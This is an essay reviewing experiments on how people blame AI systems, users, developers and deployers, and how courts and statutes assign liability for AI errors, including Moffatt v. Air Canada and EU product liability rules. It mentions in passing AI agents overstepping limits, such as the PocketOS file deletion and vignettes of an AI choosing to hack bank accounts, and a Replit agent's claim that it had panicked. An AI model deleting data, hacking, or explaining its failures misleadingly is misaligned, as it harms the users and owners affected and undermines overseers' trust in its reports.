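In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) asked about eight things people may mean by responsibility, including blame. Their vignettes described real defendants in Florida and whether each went on to commit another crime. In one study, with 200 US participants, either an AI program or a human advised a judge on whether to grant bail. In the other, with 194, either the program or a human judge decided. Participants rated statements such as "The (agent) should justify their advice" from −3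 to 3.

Participants in a study by Lima and colleagues gave humans more responsibility than AI in four senses: having the task, the authority, the necessary skills and an obligation to see that things go well. These differences were at least 0.2 points. The study found no clear difference between humans and AI in blame, causing the result or a duty to compensate.

This combination is odd because philosophers would usually expect an AI program with less skill and less of an obligation to prevent a harm to deserve less blame. Lima and colleagues suggest that people start with causation, which was similar for both. Alternatively, the blame ratings may have been too low to reveal a difference, since blame and compensation were rated lowest of all the kinds of responsibility.

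People rated having to justify the decision highest for both humans and AI. They apparently want an explanation from an AI system even when they are reluctant to blame it, which fits the distinction Baum and colleagues draw between answerability and blame. But the explanation may be of little use, as with the Replit agent's claim that it had panicked.

### Who chose the harmful step

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much an AI system decided for itself. Participants from Britain and the US read vignettes in which hacked bank accounts led to financial losses, and rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. The last two rows of the table come from a second experiment, which swapped the roles of the human and the AI.

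| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking and the AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |
| The AI orders the hacking and a human does it | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money and a human chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

Participants shifted blame towards whoever chose the hacking. Once the AI had made that choice, letting it choose the goal as well had almost no further effect on blame. Participants gave a human who made the same choice 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for the AI, so they still held humans to a stricter standard.

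Other experiments also find that autonomy affects blame, though not always in the same direction. *Who is responsible?* (2025) describes work by Furlough and colleagues in which participants blamed a non-autonomous robot about as much as environmental factors, and an autonomous one almost as much as a human. But it also cites an experiment in which people held partners more responsible when those partners seemed to have less agency.

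Carro and Lagnado then added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In another, the developer never ran the tests. Participants blamed the developer about equally in both. This goes against Zimmerman's view, under which a developer who never thought of testing might have an excuse. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the developer's conduct, because the user ordered the hacking in the first version and only asked for money in the second.

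In all these vignettes, a system uses working tools to do something forbidden. They resemble the PocketOS deletion more than a refund sent twice because a reply got lost.

### Whether blaming a machine reduces the blame left for people

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether blaming a company's AI agent reduces the blame placed on the company. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read two of four cases, such as one in which an AI system deletes a business's files, and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI.

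About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One juror assigned it 65% of the fault for deleting the files without checking with anyone, and put no separate blame on the deployer because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another thought the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had started with the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript, but they ended with different ones:

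| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. The second divided it among the others in proportion to their existing shares. The third reduced the deployer's share and more than doubled the victim's. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. The figure is 27% if we count only answers in which the victim's or user's share rose by more than a proportional split would give.

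Blaming the AI can protect a deployer even after the AI is no longer part of the case. But the first division of fault exaggerates any trade-off, because the shares must add up to 100%, so a juror who assigns more blame to the AI must assign less to someone else. The experiment also had no group that divided the fault twice without learning anything new, so some of the changes may have occurred simply because jurors reconsidered.

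Carro and Lagnado used a separate scale for each party, so participants could blame everyone fully. Adding the developer lowered the user's blame ratings but hardly affected the AI's. This suggests that people divide blame among humans more readily than between humans and machines.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people held a human more responsible for a morally bad outcome if her teammate was an AI than if it was another human, which suggests the opposite of blame being displaced onto the AI. By contrast, Carro and Lagnado cite work by Joo, who found that people who saw a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment based on publicised AI failures. When the vignette described a moral violation, people attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not more to the organisation, programmers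 or users behind it.

Some of these results are compatible because they address different questions. The experiment on teams compares an AI teammate with a human one, but it doesn't show how much blame the person would receive if they had acted alone. Working with a machine could still reduce a person's blame, though by less than working with a human colleague would.

The average ratings may also combine people who think a machine can be blamed with people who don't. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports that this belief was the most important influence on how much people blamed an AI system. Blame for developers depended on how much control people thought the developers had over the system's decision. A company may therefore benefit from describing its agent as acting on its own, if people come to see the agent as something they can blame and its developer as having little control.

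| Party | When people tend to blame it more |
|---|---|
| AI system | It chose the harmful step, and the person judging thinks machines can deserve blame |
| Developer | It seems to have controlled the system's decision |
| Deployer | Jurors treat the AI's conduct as the deployer's own |
| User | She ordered the harmful act, or failed to correct a machine she was monitoring |

### Why common judgements may be wrong

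Even a result that held in every country would only describe what people think. When Awad and colleagues warn that the public may react too weakly to a car's mistakes, they rely on a view about how much blame manufacturers deserve, and their ratings can't establish that view.

Still, these experiments can reveal judgements that are hard to defend. The third juror learned only that an AI can't bear legal fault, which is no reason to think worse of the victim relative to the deployer. In another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, the vignette described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user received 28 points of blame, compared with 50 when the AI was described as a single system, although the user had made the same request. The two groups came from different rounds of recruitment and differed in average age (45 and 38), which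 may explain some of the gap. If the description explains the rest, a company could make its users look less blameworthy by describing its product as separate parts.

People assign blame partly according to control, which philosophers require for blame. Nguyen and colleagues asked their jurors whether each party had an obligation to prevent the harm and the capacity to do so. In 84% of comparisons between parties that had contributed unintentionally, the party with more of these two attributes got at least as much fault as the other. If the same shares of fault had been assigned at random, this would have been true in 58% of comparisons.

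The wording of the question matters too. Most of Nguyen and colleagues' jurors assigned no fault to the AI, while Carro and Lagnado's participants gave an AI 74 out of 100 points of blame for choosing to hack. The studies used different cases, but they also asked different questions. The jurors had just learned legal tests of fault, while the other participants rated "blame" in whatever sense they liked. As Awad and colleagues point out, we can say that a forest fire is to blame for driving people from their homes without thinking that anyone should punish it.

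Most participants in these experiments are internet users in Britain and the US. In the first study by Lima and colleagues, 59% of participants called themselves liberal, compared with about 33% of Americans. Vignettes also state as fact what people dispute after a real accident, such as who made a mistake and who could have prevented it.

None of the four main experiments on machines varied the system's known failure rate, so they can't show whether people would blame the marketplace more for a double payment if it knew that its agent pays twice in 4% of cases rather than 0.4%. An experiment could test this by describing the same financial loss to two groups and changing only the known rate. A third group could read that the marketplace had never measured the rate.

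## How courts and statutes assign liability

Courts have to decide who pays under existing law, most of which is older than AI agents and differs from country to country. A seller who lost money to a double refund might rely on the law of negligence, contracts, mistaken payments or defective products. Each requires different proof, and only some require proof that someone was careless.

### A company's own carelessness

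In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same website where the airline stated that it gave no bereavement discount after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused to give him the reduced rate.

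In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, treated the case as a claim for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that each of five things was more likely than not: the airline owed a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and this caused a loss.

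Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The airline also pointed out that the correct information was on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. (Two slips in his arithmetic seem to have cost Moffatt $20.)

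Rivers found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care, but the airline gave him no evidence about how the chatbot worked or how often it was wrong. The ruling therefore gives no guidance on what error rate would be acceptable. An airline that produced good test results might do better. Other courts also don't have to follow a small-claims decision.

California has since limited a similar defence. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. The marketplace therefore couldn't escape liability by saying that its agent decided to resend the refund, but a seller who sued for negligence would still have to prove that the marketplace was careless.

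### Contracts that programs make

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered a failure at a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine, which was also the main trader on it. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make a matching change to the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, so the program lost its connection to other programs. Offers on the exchange dwindled. Quoine's software then calculated that two customers might be unable to repay their loans, and automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price available.

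B2C2, another trading firm, had programmed its software to fall back on a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether when it had too little market data. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. Thirteen trades went through at around 250 times that rate, and B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 knew or should have known this. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority noted that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. They therefore looked at what its programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew between writing the program and when the contracts were formed. They asked whether he knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer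 would accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to exploit such mistakes.

The trial judge found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority accepted this finding and rejected Quoine's defence. They also held that the buyers' mistake was about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract.

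Jonathan Mance, who described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", dissented and would have set the trades aside. In his view, the question was what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. When Boonen saw the trades the next morning, he emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown", which suggests that the error was obvious.

The majority's test works for a retry rule in ordinary software but is harder to apply to an AI agent that can respond differently to the same input. Nobody programmed the agent's particular response, and the developer, deployer and user may all have influenced it. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

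Part of the test could still apply, because the majority also considered what the person running a program learns before the contract forms. A deployer who discovers that its purchasing agent exploits obvious pricing errors, and leaves it running to profit from them, could therefore have the relevant knowledge. The majority required knowledge only of the type of mistake, since programmers "are not expected to be prophets". Matthias dismissed such general knowledge, arguing that error rates don't help decide who is responsible for a particular failure.

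Quoine lost partly because its contract gave it no right to cancel completed trades. The marketplace would need such a right to take a duplicate refund back out of a customer's account. Without one, it could sue for unjust enrichment. In Singapore, it would have to show that the customer received a benefit at its expense and that keeping the benefit would be unjust. A second refund seems to qualify even if the customer did nothing wrong. But she might have a defence if she had spent the money in good faith, or she might argue that the marketplace had knowingly taken a risk rather than made a mistake.

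### Electronic agents in American law

According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under the Act, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed its terms. The Act calls such programs "electronic agents", but its drafters explain that they are tools whose users are generally responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw programs that learn and act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition.

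The Act also covers mistakes. Suppose a shopper accidentally orders ten kettles instead of one from a company's automated shop. She can escape the contract if the shop gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. To do so, she must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them.

This rule applies only to people's own mistakes. If the shopper's AI agent orders ten kettles by mistake, she has to rely on the general law of mistake, unless she and the shop agreed on a way to detect errors. A shopper who delegates may therefore have less protection than one who types the order herself.

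Parties get more protection if they agree on a method of detecting errors. If only one party uses it, that party can reject a faulty order that the other would have caught by using it. Numbering orders so that duplicates stand out might count. If a buyer's agent followed the agreement but the seller's software ignored a repeated number, the buyer could perhaps reject the second order. However, the Act leaves bank transfers to other laws, so it wouldn't settle most disputes about double refunds.

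### Defective products in the European Union

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, clarifies that software counts as a product. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and that it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that Hungary adopted its law in December 2025. Baird (2026) found that by September 2026, only three of the 27 member states had finished and twelve had draft legislation.

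The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. In deciding this, a court considers, among other things:

- the effect of the product's ability to keep learning;
- the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with it;
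- when it left the manufacturer's control, which may be long after the sale if the manufacturer keeps updating it.

A developer should therefore expect a court to consider how its agent handles payment tools that sometimes time out. But a product isn't defective just because a better one exists. Releasing a new version that checks the ledger before retrying a payment wouldn't by itself make the older version, which retries without checking, defective.

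People harmed by software rarely have the records they need to prove a defect. Under the directive, someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the defendant doesn't comply, if the product broke a relevant safety rule, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If a defect is established and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

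If the claimant would still have excessive difficulty proving that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, for example because the technology is complex, she only has to show that the defect or causal link is likely. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions. Faegre Drinker reports that a group representing businesses has asked the European Commission for guidance on how to interpret them.

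A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence is narrower than the excuse Matthias gives the maker of his self-adjusting lift, that the maker couldn't predict the particular failure. If the lift's known tendency to make mistakes as it learned counted as a defect, the manufacturer could hardly call it undiscoverable.

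If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover all of it from any one of them, so she doesn't lose out when responsibility is spread among several parties, as it was at PocketOS. The companies can then settle their shares among themselves.

However, the directive wouldn't have helped the car rental firms that PocketOS served. It provides compensation only to natural persons, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for those purposes. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as money missing from a marketplace seller's account.

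People with such losses have to rely on contract or other national law, which often requires them to prove fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in October 2025, according to Giessler's (2026) seminar slides, *AI Agents & Autonomous Action*.

### Dividing fault between a driver and a manufacturer

American juries can divide fault between the person supervising an automated system and the company that made it. *Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, that killed Naibel Benavides and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot reached for a phone he had dropped, and his car drove through a junction and hit a parked vehicle.

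In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

The jury could consider both the driver's inattention and Tesla's design, whereas the criminal case after the Tempe crash concerned only the safety driver. Under the EU directive, a bystander in a similar crash could recover full compensation from the manufacturer of a defective car, even if the driver was also at fault.

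### What a measured error rate proves

A 4% error rate doesn't prove that the marketplace was careless. A court would also need to know what it would have cost to reduce the rate. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that someone is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the risk, P is the amount of the reduction.

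Suppose the average refund is $50. Over 10,000 refunds, the agent that retries blindly costs sellers $20,000 in double payments, while the one that checks the ledger costs them $2,000. The second agent makes 500 checks, which save $18,000, or $36 per check. Under Hand's test, a marketplace that doesn't check is negligent if each check costs less than $36, and an automated look-up costs far less than that.

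The remaining 0.4% is harder to judge. Idempotency keys would save another $2,000 per 10,000 refunds, or 20 cents per refund. If switching to a payment tool that accepts keys costs $30,000, the switch pays for itself after 150,000 refunds. So a large marketplace could be negligent for not switching even though a small one with the same error rate isn't. Courts don't always use this formula, but it explains why no single error rate can define reasonable care.

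Guidance can also influence what a court considers reasonable. Singapore released a framework for agentic AI in January 2026. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) describes it as apparently the only formal framework specifically about such systems. The framework recommends limiting what agents can do and keeping people accountable for them. It isn't binding, so a company isn't liable just for ignoring it, but a court could treat it as evidence of what careful companies do.

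A seller must also show that the carelessness caused her loss. If all she has is the error rates, the chance that checking would have prevented her double payment is

(4% − 0.4%) ÷ 4% = 90%

This is well above the "more likely than not" standard. But if checking had reduced the rate only to 2.5%, the chance would be 37.5%, and every seller who relied on these figures would lose, even though the marketplace's carelessness had caused 150 of the 400 double payments. Under this standard, statistics alone are enough only if the precaution would have more than halved the rate.

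The marketplace's records can solve this problem by showing which sellers a ledger check would have protected. The records are also safer evidence because courts are sometimes reluctant to decide a case on statistics alone.

Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 ruling by the EU's highest court about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. The court held that if a group of devices had a significantly higher failure rate than normal, a device from that group could count as defective even if the claimant couldn't prove that it was itself faulty. The same reasoning could apply to copies of an AI agent, since they share a model and rules. But a claimant would need a normal failure rate for comparison, and none exists yet for refund agents.

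A company that measures its agent's error rate can also create evidence against itself. Once the marketplace knows that its agent pays twice in 4% of cases, it can no longer say that double payments were unforeseeable. The EU's disclosure rules only partly remove this incentive not to test. A court can presume a defect if a company withholds evidence, but a company that never tested has no results to withhold. Negligence law handles this better because failing to test can itself be negligent.

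### Proposals for AI agents

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed in 2024 that the law should treat AI systems as risky agents without intentions. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, so a company might reduce its liability by replacing employees with software. To prevent this, Ayres and Balkin would judge the software's behaviour by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and hold the people and companies behind it responsible. Their approach could help victims get compensation in cases like Krook's example of an agent that commits fraud nobody intended, but punishing someone for a crime they didn't intend would be harder to justify.

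In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt draws on agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, and on economic research on that relationship. An agent may know more than the person it acts for, use its discretion badly or pass work to others. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work well for AI agents that act very quickly and make decisions people can't interpret.

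Agency law might make deployers liable for their agents in the way employers are liable for their employees. But an employer is usually liable only if the employee did something wrong, and it is unclear how a court would apply that to software. One way is to use Ayres and Balkin's objective standard. A clerk who sent a payment again without checking would be careless, so the marketplace would be liable if its agent did the same. Another difficulty is that employers can sometimes escape liability when an employee does something unrelated to the work, and PocketOS could say that it never asked its agent to delete anything.

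Others have suggested giving AI systems limited legal personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", so that they could be responsible for the damage they cause. But a robot can only pay for damage if it has money or insurance. Without a minimum requirement for either, a company could protect itself from liability by giving a risky system its own legal status and almost no funds. Personhood makes more sense for a system without an identifiable owner, like the self-funding agent that Leibo and colleagues imagine.

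### Who could recover the money

The table applies these rules to 10,000 refunds and shows which of the resulting losses someone could recover.

| Legal route | What the claimant must show | Blind agent, 400 double payments | Careful agent, 40 double payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The marketplace promised to charge the seller only once | All 400, unless the terms limit liability | All 40, unless the terms limit liability |
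| Negligence | Carelessness caused the loss | About 360, or all 400 if keys were affordable | All 40 if keys were affordable, otherwise none |
| Strict liability for the agent's mistakes | The agent caused the loss | All 400 | All 40 |
| Liability based on how a careful clerk would act | The agent fell below that standard | About 360 | None |
| EU product liability | A defect caused damage of a listed type | None | None |
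| Unjust enrichment, against the customer | The customer received money by mistake | Up to 400 | Up to 40 |

Contract law is probably the sellers' best option. In common-law countries, someone who breaks a contractual promise is usually liable even if they took care, so a court could make the marketplace repay all 40 sellers without finding anyone to blame. The court could rely on the marketplace's promise to the sellers and wouldn't need to decide whether the AI agent is an agent in the philosophical sense. Strict liability would also allow this, but only if a statute or an existing legal rule covered this kind of loss.

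The contract may limit what the seller can recover. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* argues that users who accept a provider's terms become responsible for using the service safely, except for serious bugs. Courts don't always enforce such terms. Air Canada also relied on its contract with Moffatt, but lost that argument because it never showed the tribunal the relevant clause. The EU directive bars companies from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured person, but this doesn't help a seller whose loss falls outside the directive.

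Someone without a contract may have no claim. The rental firms in the PocketOS case, for example, had no evident contract with Cursor or Railway. Common-law courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness. Moffatt's claim fell under an exception for people who reasonably rely on a false statement. The rental firms would probably have to sue PocketOS, whose contract with them might limit what they could recover.

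A valid claim may also not be worth pursuing. A seller who loses $50 is unlikely to hire a lawyer, and may not notice the loss if the marketplace's ledger omits one of the payments. If the marketplace goes bankrupt, a judgment against it may be worth little. The EU directive allows but doesn't require member states to set up funds for injured people when the liable company is insolvent.
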